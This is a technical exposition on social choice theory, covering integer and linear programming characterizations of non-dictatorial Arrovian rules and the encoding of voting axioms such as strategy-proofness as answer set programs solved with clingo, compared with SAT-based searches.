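The number of voters makes no difference to whether a domain has a non-dictatorial Arrovian rule. Kalai and Muller (1977) first proved this in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, and Sethuraman and colleagues proved it using the integer program. The step from two voters to n is easy, because the n-voter rule can apply the two-voter rule to voters 1 and 2 and ignore everyone else.

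The proof of the converse, slightly rearranged from theirs, starts from a non-dictatorial rule for n voters. Suppose that for some set S, d_S(a,b) is 1 for some pairs and 0 for others, leaving aside pairs on which all allowed rankings agree. We then get a two-voter rule by giving everyone in S voter 1's ballot and everyone else voter 2's. Voter 1 prevails on some pairs but not on others, so neither voter is a dictator.

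If there is no such S, each set of voters either *wins*, meaning that d_S(a,b) = 1 for all pairs, or loses on all of them. Whenever a set wins, the voters outside it lose. If we divide the voters into three groups, treat each group as one voter, and exactly one group wins on its own, that group is a dictator over the other two. This cannot happen for every division. If it did, a smallest winning set would have just one member, because a larger one could be split in two and one of the parts would win. Every set containing that member would then win, and the original rule would be dictatorial.

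Some division therefore has zero, two or three groups that win on their own. In each case, one can get a two-voter rule by giving the third voter a fixed ballot p:

- If no group wins alone, the three decide by majority. When voters 1 and 2 disagree about a pair, p decides.
- If two groups win alone, the third is what Sethuraman and colleagues call a born loser, who never prevails unless everyone agrees. When voters 1 and 2 disagree, the output is the opposite of p.
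- If all three groups win alone, a fixed ballot could override voters 1 and 2 even when they agree, which would violate unanimity. But such a rule can only exist if the domain never allows all of acb, abc and cab. With one of these orders in each group, everyone would prefer a to b, one group would enforce b over c and another c over a. These are also the only ballots on which the born-loser rule could cycle, so that rule works on the domain and the previous case applies.

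In these rules, the fixed ballot settles every disagreement between voters 1 and 2, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other, so neither is a dictator. Since the full domain has only dictatorships for two voters, it has only dictatorships for any number of voters, which completes the proof of Arrow's theorem.

The number of voters does matter when the rule must be anonymous. Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra (2006), in *Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions*, replace d_S(a,b) with d_r(a,b), where r is the number of voters in S. They also require the rule to be monotonic, so that additional support for a over b never moves b above a. Their example is a domain of nine rankings of six alternatives. With two voters, the constraints imply d_1(D,A) = d_1(A,D), but these two integers must add up to 1, so no suitable rule exists. The domain has a suitable rule for every odd number of voters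 but for no even number. This refuted a 1982 claim that a rule for three voters guarantees one for every larger number.

### Where the linear relaxation is enough

Linear programs are usually much easier to solve than 0–1 programs, so it helps to know when the relaxation describes the same rules. The relaxation's solutions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, whose corners are the solutions that are not averages of other solutions. A linear objective reaches its best value at some corner. If every corner consists of zeros and ones, linear programming can find the best rule.

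Sethuraman and colleagues prove this for alternatives on a line, the domain on which electing the median favourite is strategy-proof. Its rankings are called *single-peaked*. The proof turns any fractional solution d into a rule at random. Draw a threshold Z uniformly between 0 and 1. For each set S and each pair with a to the left of b, round as follows:

- Set d'_S(a,b) to 1 if d_S(a,b) > Z, and to 0 otherwise.
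- Set d'_S(b,a) to 1 if d_S(b,a) ≥ 1 − Z, and to 0 otherwise.

Values of 1 stay at 1, which preserves unanimity. If T is the set of voters outside S, then d_T(b,a) = 1 − d_S(a,b). So d_S(a,b) exceeds Z exactly when d_T(b,a) is less than 1 − Z. Exactly one of the two becomes 1, which preserves the complement constraints.

The no-cycle constraints take one more idea. Let a, b and c lie on the line from left to right, so that voters can only have the orders abc, bac, bca and cba. Could the rounded solution rank a above b, b above c and c above a? Let H be the voters who prefer a to b and J those who prefer c to a. If everyone with the order cba switched to bca, H and J would stay the same, but now all voters would prefer b to c. The no-cycle constraint for the new profile is therefore

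d_H(a,b) + 1 + d_J(c,a) ≤ 2,

so d_H(a,b) and d_J(c,a) add up to at most 1. For both to become 1, the first would have to exceed Z and the second would have to be at least 1 − Z, which would make their sum greater than 1. The cycle in the opposite direction is impossible for the same reason, with voters switching from abc to bac.

So every threshold gives an Arrovian rule, and d_S(a,b) is rounded to 1 with probability d_S(a,b). The fractional solution is therefore an average of rules, and it can be a corner only if it is itself a rule. Sethuraman and colleagues also state the theorem for smaller single-peaked domains. However, the proof requires the ballots bca and bac to be available for the switch, so it covers the domain of all single-peaked rankings but not every subdomain.

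Rounding can also produce new rules from old ones. Averaging the two dictatorships for two voters sets every d(a,b) to one half. With a threshold below one half, the rounded rule ranks the left alternative of each pair above the right one if at least one voter does. Its top alternative is the further left of the two favourites, so it extends the leftmost-favourite choice rule to a full ranking. With a threshold above one half, the rounded rule favours the right alternative in the same way.

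### Fractional corners

On other domains the relaxation can have corners that are not rules. The inequalities with three variables cause these corners, since those with two variables always produce 0–1 corners on their own.

Sethuraman and colleagues give an example with three alternatives and two voters. In the letters used here, the domain is {ABC, BCA, CAB, ACB}, the three rankings from Condorcet's profile and one more. The earlier rule, which ranks A above C, C above B and B above A whenever the voters disagree, now fails. The ballots ACB and BCA disagree on all three pairs and produce a cycle. The six arrows remain, and the new ranking adds two constraints:

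d(A,C) + d(C,B) ≤ 1 + d(A,B),

d(B,A) ≤ d(B,C) + d(C,A).

This program has nine 0–1 solutions, two of which are the dictatorships. It also has two fractional corners. One sets d(A,B) = 0, the other sets d(B,A) = 1, and both set the remaining five variables to one half.

One can check by hand that the first is not an average of rules. In every rule in the average, d(A,B) would be 0, so at most one of d(A,C) and d(C,B) could be 1. Their averages add up to 1, so exactly one of them would be 1 in each rule. The arrows give d(B,C) ≤ d(A,C) and d(C,A) ≤ d(C,B). The two sides of each inequality have equal averages, so they would also be equal in each rule. Then exactly one of d(B,C) and d(C,A) would be 1 in each rule, and since neither can exceed d(B,A), d(B,A) would be 1 in every rule, which contradicts its average of one half.

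Two further inequalities remove both corners without losing any rule:

d(B,C) + d(C,A) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,A) ≤ d(A,C) + d(C,B).

Every rule satisfies the left inequality. If d(B,A) = 0, the arrows make d(B,C) and d(C,A) equal to 0 too. If d(B,A) = 1, the inequality follows from the first of the two constraints above, because d(B,C) + d(C,A) ≤ d(A,C) + d(C,B) ≤ 1 + d(A,B). The right inequality follows from the left one by replacing each d(a,b) with 1 − d(b,a). Sethuraman and colleagues have a general method for finding such inequalities, and with three alternatives it removes the fractional corners on every domain.

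Fractional corners would matter less if the relaxation at least showed whether a non-dictatorial rule exists. With three alternatives it does: whenever it has a solution that is not a mixture of the two dictatorships, a non-dictatorial rule exists too. With four alternatives this is no longer true. The counterexample, again with the letters changed, is the domain

{DBCA, DCAB, ABDC, ACBD, BDCA, BCAD, CDAB}.

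The alternatives B, C and D appear in all six orders, so the argument for Arrow's theorem makes their six variables equal. Arrows from the triples containing A and D add four more variables to this group, so ten of the 12 variables share a single value t. Only d(A,B) and d(B,A) can differ from t. The alternatives A, B and C appear in exactly the four orders of the previous example, so the same two constraints apply and become 2t ≤ 1 + d(A,B) and d(B,A) ≤ 2t. The arrows also require d(A,B) ≤ t ≤ d(B,A).

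If t is 0 or 1, both remaining variables must equal t, so the only rules are the two dictatorships. The relaxation also allows t = 1/2 with d(A,B) = 0 and d(B,A) = 1, a solution that no mixture of the two dictatorships can produce.

Sethuraman and colleagues checked all domains with four alternatives. There are 2^24 sets of rankings, almost 17 million, but the constraints depend only on which orders of three alternatives occur. This leaves 77,850 sets of such orders, or 3,315 if sets that differ only in the alternatives' names are counted once. In every case, adding the inequalities from their recipe to the original constraints gave a polytope whose corners are exactly the Arrovian rules. They did not know whether this holds for five or more alternatives, but suspected that it does not.

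For larger numbers of alternatives, even writing down the program can be hard, because its constraints depend on which orders of three alternatives occur in the allowed rankings. If the allowed rankings are listed, one can read these orders off the list. But a short list of forbidden orders can also define a domain with an enormous number of rankings. Sethuraman and colleagues prove that it is then NP-complete to decide whether a given order of three alternatives occurs in any allowed ranking.

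### The same method for choice rules

Linear programming shows that the mathematics of Arrow's theorem is "remarkably close" to that of mechanism design, the study of rules for people who may misreport their preferences, as Vohra (2011) puts it in *Arrow's Theorem and Its Consequences*. Conceptually, the two have little to do with each other. For example, the variables g_S(a,b) from the previous section, for Pareto efficient and monotonic choice rules, have nearly the same constraints as d_S(a,b), but g_S(a,b) = 1 means only that b loses, and a third alternative may win instead of a.

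For choice rules, which do not have to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, monotonicity ensures that a single variable is enough for all profiles in which the same voters prefer a to b. Suppose that b wins at one of these profiles. If every voter moves a and b to the top of their ballot without changing the order of the two, no alternative rises above b, so b still wins. It also keeps winning however the voters rearrange the alternatives below the top two. So if b loses at one profile with a and b on top, it loses at every profile where the same voters prefer a to b. This argument requires a domain in which each ordered pair can occupy the top two places.

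Again g_S(a,b) + g_T(b,a) = 1, where T contains the voters outside S, and there are arrows between pairs. If the graph they form is strongly connected, each set S either wins on all pairs or loses on all pairs. Monotonicity also implies that a winning set still wins when voters are added to it. If a single voter forms a winning set, that voter is therefore a dictator.

Otherwise, split a smallest winning set into two parts. Let one part report abc, the other cab, and all remaining voters bca, with any other alternatives ranked below these three. This is Condorcet's profile with groups in place of voters. The whole winning set prefers a to b, so b loses. The first part is too small to win, so the voters outside it form a winning set. They prefer c to a, so a loses. The second part is also too small, and everyone outside it prefers b to c, so c loses. Any other alternative loses because the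 whole winning set prefers a to it. No winner is left, so some single voter must be a winning set.

This proof requires only that every suitable choice rule satisfies the constraints on g. Sethuraman and colleagues show the converse, that every 0–1 solution comes from a rule, for ranking rules but not for choice rules.

### Redundant constraints and ties

The two-voter program of Sethuraman and colleagues contains more inequalities than it needs. Busetto, Codognato and Tonin, in *Kalai and Muller's Possibility Theorem*, show that the complement constraints make half of them redundant. For example, d_S(c,a) ≤ d_S(b,a) is the same as

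1 − d_T(a,c) ≤ 1 − d_T(a,b),

which is just d_T(a,b) ≤ d_T(a,c), an inequality of the other kind for the voters outside S. The two inequalities with three variables are equivalent in the same way. Busetto and colleagues prove that for two voters the shorter list has exactly the same solutions as the full set of no-cycle constraints. With three voters it does not. Majority rule gives each set of voters the same value on all pairs, which satisfies every inequality on the shorter list, yet it still cycles at Condorcet's profile.

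None of these programs allows ties in the output, whereas Arrow did. In *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, Busetto, Codognato and Tonin add a third possible value for d_S(a,b), one half, which stands for a tie between a and b. Voters still report rankings without ties. The unanimity and complement constraints stay the same, and so does the no-cycle constraint as long as its three terms are all 0 or 1. If any term is one half, the three must instead satisfy

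d_H(a,b) + d_I(b,c) + d_J(c,a) = 3/2.

If a and b tie, c must be below both, above both or tied with both. The last two terms are then 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or one half each, so they add up to 1. With this change, the solutions correspond one to one to all Arrovian rules, with or without ties. However, the program is no longer an ordinary linear one, because the values of the variables determine which constraint applies.

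A value of one half in the linear relaxation need not represent a tie. In the first fractional corner above, d(B,C) is one half. If this meant a tie, B and C would tie when voter 1 reports BCA and voter 2 reports CAB. Both voters prefer C to A, so C would rank above A, and B, being tied with C, would also rank above A. Then d(B,A) would be 1, but in this corner it is one half.

The same reasoning extends Arrow's theorem for two voters to rules with ties. If one variable in the circle of six inequalities were one half, the next would have to be 1, and so would all the others, including the first, which is a contradiction. Busetto, Codognato and Tonin (2017) restate the theorem for any number of voters in *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions, Simple Majority Rule, and Integer Programming*.

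Busetto and colleagues show that every domain with a non-dictatorial Arrovian rule that produces ties also has one without ties, so allowing ties never turns an impossibility into a possibility on smaller domains. Their counterexample to the converse is the domain {ABCD, CADB, DCBA, BDAC}. For two voters, ranking the alternatives alphabetically wherever the ballots disagree gives a non-dictatorial rule. For example, the ballots DCBA and CADB produce CADB. But ties are impossible on this domain. The arrows run both ways between (C,A) and (C,B), so if d(C,A) were one half, d(C,B) would have to be 1, and then d(C,A) would have to be 1 as well. Each of the 12 ordered pairs has a partner of this kind.

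## Writing the axioms as an answer set program

With two voters and three alternatives, the pairwise form of strategy-proofness takes 1,080 linear constraints. An answer set program can state the same axiom in a line or two, because its lines may contain variables and the software generates the individual cases. The programmer describes what a solution looks like instead of writing an algorithm that finds one. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) illustrates this approach with Sudoku.

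### Facts, rules and the reduct

To avoid confusion with voting rules, we will call the rules of an answer set program lines. A line is written "head :- body.", where ":-" stands for "if", and a line without a body is a fact. Here is a program of three lines about an election between a and b:

```
loses(b).
wins(a) :- not loses(a).
wins(b) :- not loses(b).
```

The program begins with the fact that b loses. The other two lines use *default negation*: a wins if there is no way to derive that a loses, and likewise for b.

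Konczak (2006), in *Voting Theory in Answer Set Programming*, writes the test for an answer set as an equation. The *reduct* Π^X is what remains of a program Π after the test has used the candidate set X to eliminate every "not". If Cn(Π^X) is the set of all statements that follow from the reduct, X is an answer set exactly when

Cn(Π^X) = X.

Two candidates show how the test works:

- Let X = {loses(b), wins(a)}. The line for wins(b) disappears because X contains loses(b), and the line for wins(a) becomes a fact. The reduct yields exactly loses(b) and wins(a), so X is an answer set.
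- Let X = {loses(b), loses(a)}. Both lines with "not" disappear, and the reduct yields only loses(b). Nothing in the program supports loses(a), so X is not an answer set.

The program's only answer set is {loses(b), wins(a)}. In propositional logic, its second line means only that a wins or loses, so a SAT solver would find six satisfying assignments, including one in which both a and b lose and nobody wins.

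Lines without a head are known as *integrity constraints*. Adding ":- wins(a)." to the example leaves no answer set at all.

Lines with braces instead create options. The line "{wins(a); wins(b)}." allows each statement to be in or out, which gives four answer sets, as *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) explains for a similar line. Numbers around the braces limit how many of the statements may hold, so "1 {wins(a); wins(b)} 1." has two answer sets with one winner each. These lines are usually called "choice rules", but we will call them brace lines to avoid confusion with the unrelated choice rules of social choice theory. *Quantifying over Optimum Answer Sets* (2024) treats them as shorthand for ordinary lines. For example, the pair "wins(a) :- not loses(a)." and "loses(a) :- not wins(a)." leaves open whether a wins.

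### A program for two voters and three alternatives

The following program searches for choice rules that are Pareto efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. It starts with facts:

```
alt(a). alt(b). alt(c).
ranking(abc,a,b,c). ranking(acb,a,c,b). ranking(bac,b,a,c).
ranking(bca,b,c,a). ranking(cab,c,a,b). ranking(cba,c,b,a).
```

There are three alternatives and six rankings. Each ranking has a name, followed by its alternatives from best to worst. In these programs, capital letters are variables, so particular alternatives and rankings need lower-case names. The next lines derive preferences and profiles:

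```
prefers(R,X,Y) :- ranking(R,X,Y,Z).
prefers(R,X,Z) :- ranking(R,X,Y,Z).
prefers(R,Y,Z) :- ranking(R,X,Y,Z).
profile(R,S)   :- ranking(R,_,_,_), ranking(S,_,_,_).
```

A voter with ranking R prefers the first alternative to the second, the first to the third, and the second to the third. A comma means "and", and an underscore stands for any value. The last line makes every pair of rankings a profile in which voter 1 reports R and voter 2 reports S, which gives all 36. A single brace line then fills in the table of winners:

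```
1 { wins(R,S,X) : alt(X) } 1 :- profile(R,S).
```

For every profile, exactly one of the statements wins(R,S,a), wins(R,S,b) and wins(R,S,c) must hold. If the program ended here, it would have 3^36 answer sets, one for each choice rule.

Lifschitz (2016), in *Achievements in Answer Set Programming*, advises programmers to note after each line what it has achieved, meaning a property that all answer sets keep however the program continues. This is easy for integrity constraints, which can only remove answer sets. The first one achieves Pareto efficiency:

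```
:- wins(R,S,Y), prefers(R,X,Y), prefers(S,X,Y).
```

No alternative Y may win if both voters prefer the same X to it. The line covers 54 cases, which together exclude 42 statements about winners. These correspond to the 42 variables that the linear program fixes at 0. The line for anonymity is shorter:

```
:- wins(R,S,X), not wins(S,R,X).
```

If X wins, X must still win when the voters swap ballots. The last line is for strategy-proofness:

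```
:- wins(R,S,X), wins(T,S,Y), prefers(R,Y,X).
```

Voter 1 has the true ranking R and could report T instead, while voter 2 reports S both times. The line removes every rule under which the lie replaces X with an alternative Y that voter 1 prefers. It covers 540 combinations of a profile, a lie and a pair of alternatives, which is half of the 1,080 pairwise constraints. It also covers 108 harmless cases in which T equals R. The line only rules out lies by voter 1, but that is enough because, under anonymity, voter 1 could gain as much as voter 2 by lying if their ballots were swapped.

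Clingo, which combines the tools gringo and clasp from the University of Potsdam, can run such a program. The *Potassco User Guide* (Gebser, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) calls gringo a grounder, meaning that it replaces lines that contain variables with their individual cases. Clasp searches for answer sets.

### Counting rules and counting violations

The program has no answer set, as the hand proof for the linear constraints implies. Changing a few lines answers other questions:

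| Change to the program | Answer sets |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Drop Pareto efficiency | 9 |
| Drop anonymity, add strategy-proofness for voter 2 | 2 |
| Drop strategy-proofness | 13,824 |
| Delete the rankings acb and cab | 3 |

Endriss's list of the 17 strategy-proof rules explains two of these numbers. Nine of the 17 are anonymous: the three that always elect the same alternative, and the six under which a fixed member of a pair wins unless both voters prefer the other. Of the 17, only the two dictatorships are Pareto efficient. Without strategy-proofness, the winner at one profile does not restrict the winner at another, except that anonymity requires the same winner when the two voters swap rankings, which reduces the 36 profiles to 21 cases. Pareto efficiency leaves two possible winners in nine of these cases, three in another three, and one in the rest, so there are 2^9 × 3^3 = 13,824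 rules. Deleting the rankings acb and cab leaves those that are single-peaked when the alternatives lie on a line in the order a, b, c. In each of the three answer sets for this domain, the winner is the median of the two voters' top choices and one fixed imaginary vote.

When no rule meets all the axioms, one can ask how close a rule can come. A *weak constraint* begins with ":~" and puts a price on violations instead of forbidding them. Here it replaces the line for strategy-proofness:

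```
:~ wins(R,S,X), wins(T,S,Y), prefers(R,Y,X). [1,R,S,T]
```

Each violation now adds a penalty of 1, and the solver looks for an answer set with the lowest total. The letters after the 1 ensure that each violation is counted separately. *Technical Report* (2018), a paper on merging linguistic annotations, defines the total as a sum over a set of tuples, so identical tuples count once. If the brackets contained only the 1, a rule with a hundred successful lies would get the same penalty as a rule with one. Different weights could penalise some lies more than others, for instance those that get voters their favourite.

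Voter 1 has 180 possible lies, five for each of the 36 profiles. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, four of them succeed: a voter with the ranking CAB who faces BAC or BCA can report ABC or ACB and get A instead of B. The minimum is 1. One rule that achieves it elects A if either voter ranks A first, and the common favourite if both rank B first or both rank C first. This leaves four unordered profiles:

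| Ballots | Winner |
|---|---|
| {BAC, CAB} | A |
| {BCA, CAB} | C |
| {BAC, CBA} | B |
| {BCA, CBA} | B |

A voter can lie successfully in only one case: if their true ranking is CBA and the other voter reports BCA, reporting CAB changes the winner from B to C. Every anonymous and Pareto efficient rule allows at least one successful lie, because none is strategy-proof. The optimum therefore gives more information than "no answer set", which would be the result whether the best rule allowed one successful lie or dozens.

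### Computing the winners of a known rule

Most published answer set programs about voting solve the easier problem of computing who wins under one given voting rule and one given profile. Borda's rule, for example, gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. Lifschitz remarks that a program for this rule has no part that generates or tests candidate solutions. It only derives the scores and the winner, so it has a single answer set.

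Konczak's program is of this type, although she allows voters to leave some pairs of alternatives unranked. A *possible winner* wins for at least one way of completing the ballots, and a *necessary winner* wins for all of them. Her program, written for the solver DLV, handles Borda and plurality winners, as well as Condorcet winners, which beat every other alternative by majority. She applies it to a research group choosing a time to meet, but reports no running times. Konczak presents her work as the first to combine voting theory with answer set programming. An abstract in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Answer Set Programming and Constraints*, the proceedings of a 2005 seminar at Dagstuhl, had already proposed a variant of answer set programming for collective decisions.

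For Borda and plurality, Konczak's program lists an alternative as a possible winner if its highest possible score is at least the lowest possible score of each rival. This test can admit alternatives that cannot win. Suppose one voter ranks A first, and three others rank A last without ordering B and C. Under plurality, A has one point, and the lowest possible score for B and for C is zero, so the program lists A. But the other three votes must go to B or C, so one of them always gets at least two points. The mistake is in the encoding, so even a correct solver will list A.

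The largest collection of voting rules is in Democratix, a tool by Charwat and Pfandler, in *DEMOCRATIX*, that covers eleven of them. For eight, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, computing the winners takes only polynomial time. The other three are much harder:

- Kemeny's rule looks for a ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the ballots and elects its top alternative.
- Dodgson's rule elects the alternatives that need the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become Condorcet winners.
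- Young's rule removes as few ballots as possible to produce a Condorcet winner.

The programs for these rules do have to search. The program for Kemeny's rule guesses a ranking and uses a weak constraint to minimise its distance from the voters' rankings. A revised version instead guesses the order of each pair of alternatives, attaches the penalty directly to each guess, and discards cycles.

Charwat and Pfandler tested the programs on all 227 elections with complete, strict rankings that the PrefLib library contained in February 2014, with a limit of ten minutes each. The eight easy rules took at most 1.6 seconds. The results for the others look good too, but 223 of the elections have a Condorcet winner, and the programs for Dodgson's and Young's rules check for one before they start searching. The remaining four elections are a better test of these two:

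| Program | Solved, of 227 | Solved without a Condorcet winner, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 204 | 2 |
| Kemeny, revised | 218 | 3 |
| Dodgson | 225 | 2 |
| Young | 224 | 2 |

On random elections with 100,000 voters and ten alternatives, the revision cut the average time for Kemeny's rule from about 364 seconds to 48. The time grew exponentially with the number of alternatives but only linearly with the number of voters. A search over voting rules could never handle this many voters, but Democratix can because it processes only one profile.

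*Answer Set Programming for Judgment Aggregation*, by de Haan and Slavkovik, covers a more general problem. In judgment aggregation, voters accept or reject logically connected statements, called issues, and the collective judgments must be consistent. In the paper's example, 17 voters judge five issues, and accepting issues 1 and 3 requires accepting issue 4. Majorities accept 1 and 3 but reject 4. The program treats the group as an extra voter with unknown judgments, uses a brace line to choose "yes" or "no" on each issue, and removes inconsistent combinations.

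An optimisation statement then selects the outcome. The Kemeny procedure maximises the number of individual judgments that agree with the collective ones. In this example it accepts all five issues, with 49 agreements. The leximax procedure satisfies the largest majorities first. It accepts issue 3 (13 votes) and rejects issue 4 (11 votes), so it has to reject issue 1, although ten voters accept it. The two programs differ in only one expression. If N voters hold a judgment, Kemeny gives it weight N at priority 1, and leximax gives it weight 1 at priority N. De Haan and Slavkovik prove that the optimal answer sets correspond one to one to the outcomes of each procedure, but they report no running times. Their encoding also covers voting, where the issues are statements such as "X is better than Y" and transitivity is a constraint.

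One of their programs does cover all profiles at once. Majority voting always gives a consistent outcome if every inconsistent set of judgments contains an inconsistent pair. The program searches for a counterexample to this condition, an inconsistent set of three or more judgments that becomes consistent if you remove any one of them. If the program has no answer set, majority voting is always consistent for those issues. In the example with 17 voters, accepting 1 and 3 while rejecting 4 is such a counterexample.

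*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) adds an encoding for a procedure that aims to treat voters equally. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues, 2018) encodes the problem of deciding whether an organiser can make a favoured candidate win under Kemeny's rule, for instance by adding a few other candidates. It shows that this problem is typically harder than those SAT solvers handle well, but that answer set programs can still express it. A search for a voting rule does not need this extra expressive power, because checking a complete table of winners against the axioms is fast relative to the table's size.

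### Axioms applied to a single profile

Axioms can also determine the outcome of a single election without anyone choosing a voting rule. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, justify an outcome by showing that every rule satisfying certain axioms must return it. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan (2022), in *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, turn such justifications into step-by-step proofs. They allow ties, so an outcome is a set of winners, and the number of voters may vary.

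In their example, voters 1 and 2 prefer E to K and voter 3 prefers K to E. Besides anonymity and neutrality, they use *faithfulness*, which requires that a voter who votes alone get their favourite, and *reinforcement*, which requires that when the outcomes of two separate groups overlap, the combined group elect exactly the overlap. To prove that E must be the only winner, start with voter 1 alone, for whom the outcome is {E} by faithfulness. There are two cases for voters 2 and 3:

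- If their outcome is {E}, reinforcement gives {E} for all three voters.
- If it is {K} or {E, K}, swap the names E and K. By neutrality, the outcome becomes {E} or {E, K}. But the new profile contains the same two ballots with the voters swapped, so by anonymity the outcome has not changed. It must be {E, K}, which overlaps with voter 1's {E} only in E, and reinforcement again gives {E}.

Boixel and colleagues find such proofs in two stages. A SAT-based tool first extracts a minimal unsatisfiable set of axiom instances, which are the requirements that an axiom imposes on particular profiles. For E, four instances are enough, one per axiom. The reader would still have to work out how these instances combine into a proof, so in the second stage clingo generates trees of proof steps, removes those with an invalid step or an unfinished branch, and minimises the number of steps. This took a few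 minutes for a proof as small as the one above. Using clingo is more flexible than writing a special algorithm, because changing the criterion for a good proof requires only a different optimisation statement.

The method must also check that some voting rule satisfies all the axioms, because contradictory axioms would justify any outcome. If the tree starts with no assumption about the outcome, a completed proof is an impossibility theorem for the profiles involved. In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) made the search for the instances fast enough for small elections of practical interest.

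Schmidtlein's master's thesis *Voting by Axioms* (2022) turns this into a voting method. The group ranks sets of axioms by importance and, for each profile, adopts the outcome forced by the highest-ranked set that forces one. Schmidtlein and Endriss, in a paper also called *Voting by Axioms*, give an example that ranks the Condorcet axiom above a set of axioms that only Borda's rule satisfies. The Condorcet axiom requires that a Condorcet winner be the only winner. The result is Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winners otherwise.

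To check whether axioms force an outcome, Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest giving a SAT solver the axioms and the claim that the outcome is different. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the axioms force the outcome. The same test works with the answer set program above. On the domain with three answer sets, for example, the program's axioms force a winner only when the two voters have the same favourite.

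Schmidtlein and Endriss show that deciding each profile separately works for axioms about one profile at a time, such as Pareto efficiency. On the profiles where such an axiom belongs to the decisive set, the outcomes agree with some voting rule that satisfies the axiom everywhere. Axioms that connect profiles, such as anonymity, have no such guarantee, because different sets of axioms may decide the connected profiles. A search over whole rules avoids this problem by choosing the outcomes for all profiles together.

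### How often researchers have searched with each tool

No one seems to have published a search over whole voting rules that uses an answer set program. De Haan and Slavkovik list only two earlier answer set programs for voting, Konczak's and Charwat and Pfandler's, and both compute winners. Boixel and colleagues do work with axioms, but they use SAT-based tools to find the relevant instances.

Researchers have commonly used SAT solvers for such searches since Tang and Lin's work in the late 2000s. Lederer's bibliography alone includes SAT searches for strategy-proof rules and for rules under which no voter gains by abstaining, and an SMT search over lottery rules. According to Schmidtlein and Endriss, most of this work supports proofs of impossibility theorems.

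The two tools can express the same search, since the answer sets of a program like the one above match the solutions of the 0–1 program. The answer set program is easier to write. SAT solvers usually take a file in which every variable is a number and a minus sign means "not", so researchers need a separate program to generate the cases. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) describes how to number the variables.

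SAT is probably popular partly because its standard tools can extract a minimal unsatisfiable set after a search fails. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) uses such a set as the basis for a proof that people can read. The result "no answer set" does not by itself show which of the several hundred cases caused the contradiction.

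## When two encodings admit the same rules

Two encodings are *equivalent* if they admit the same rules, meaning that their solutions describe the same set of rules. An exhaustive search with either encoding then finds every rule that the other admits. The encodings may still have different numbers of solutions, because several solutions of one encoding may describe the same rule.

An impossibility proof needs only a weaker relation between the two encodings, namely that either both have a solution or neither does. None of the nine contradictory clauses that Geist and Peters extracted for the majority criterion forbids two winners at the same profile. Such clauses are unnecessary here. If an assignment satisfies all the other clauses but lets several alternatives win at some profiles, we can keep one winner at each profile, choosing the majority's favourite where there is one, and delete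 the rest. The clauses for strategy-proofness still hold because they only forbid combinations of wins. Leaving out the "no two winners" clauses therefore cannot turn an impossibility into a possibility, although some solutions no longer describe choice rules. The argument fails for ontoness, because the deletion might remove an alternative's only win.

### One constraint in three notations

Suppose voter 1's true ranking is CAB and voter 2 reports BAC. Call this profile P, and let P' be the profile after voter 1 reports ABC instead. Voter 1 prefers A to B, so a strategy-proof rule that elects B at P cannot elect A at P'.

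| Notation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Logical clause | not x[P,B] or not x[P',A] |
| 0–1 inequality | x[P,B] + x[P',A] ≤ 1 |
| Integrity constraint | `:- wins(cab,bac,b), wins(abc,bac,a).` |

Each line excludes one of the four combinations of values and allows the other three. The same translation works for any clause. The integrity constraint lists the opposite of every part, because a clause fails only when all its parts are false. For example, "p or not q" becomes ":- not p, q.", which has the same form as the line for anonymity.

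### Why the solutions correspond one to one

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, each clause and its inequality hold for the same assignments. The satisfying assignments are therefore exactly the 0–1 solutions of the inequalities. Answer sets need a longer argument, because an answer set may contain only statements that the program supports. For the program with two voters and three alternatives, the argument has three steps.

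1. The program derives the profiles and preferences from its facts without using "not", so they are the same in every answer set.
2. The brace line can support any table of winners. Written out, it contains two lines for each statement w about a winner, "w :- not v." and "v :- not w.", where v means that w does not hold. If a candidate set contains w but not v, the test deletes the second line and turns the first into the fact w. If it contains v but not w, the reverse happens. Either way, the program derives exactly what the candidate contains. The statements about winners do not depend on each other, so this works for every combination of them.
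3. The requirement of one winner per profile and the axioms act as integrity constraints, which can only remove answer sets. The tables that remain have one winner per profile and violate no axiom.

So each answer set contains the table of one choice rule, and each rule that satisfies the axioms appears in exactly one answer set. In the corresponding proof for ranking rules, Sethuraman and colleagues also had to show that the variables for pairs of alternatives form a ranking. This step is unnecessary here because the variables list the table directly.

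Additional variables can make the number of solutions exceed the number of rules. If an axiom is not already a list of clauses, Geist and Peters recommend a standard transformation that introduces new variables as abbreviations for longer expressions. Each rule still has one solution as long as every abbreviation is true exactly when its expression is. If the clauses require only that the expression implies the abbreviation, the abbreviation can take either value when the expression is false. The solver may then list the same rule several times, although this does not affect whether a rule exists.

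### Definitions that refer to themselves

The correspondence can fail when a program defines something recursively. Suppose we require the winner to have a chain of majority victories leading to every other alternative. An answer set program can define such chains in two lines:

```
chain(P,X,Y) :- majority(P,X,Y).
chain(P,X,Z) :- chain(P,X,Y), majority(P,Y,Z).
```

The obvious translation into logic says that there is a chain from X to Z if and only if X beats Z, or there is a chain from X to some Y that beats Z. Suppose the ballots are BCDA, CDBA and DBCA. Majorities prefer B to C, C to D and D to B, and everyone ranks A last. A SAT solver can still satisfy the formula by setting chains from A to B, C and D to true, because the chain to C follows from the one to B, the chain to D from the one to C, and the chain to B from the one to D. So A may win. The answer set program derives no chain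 from A, because these three chains depend only on one another.

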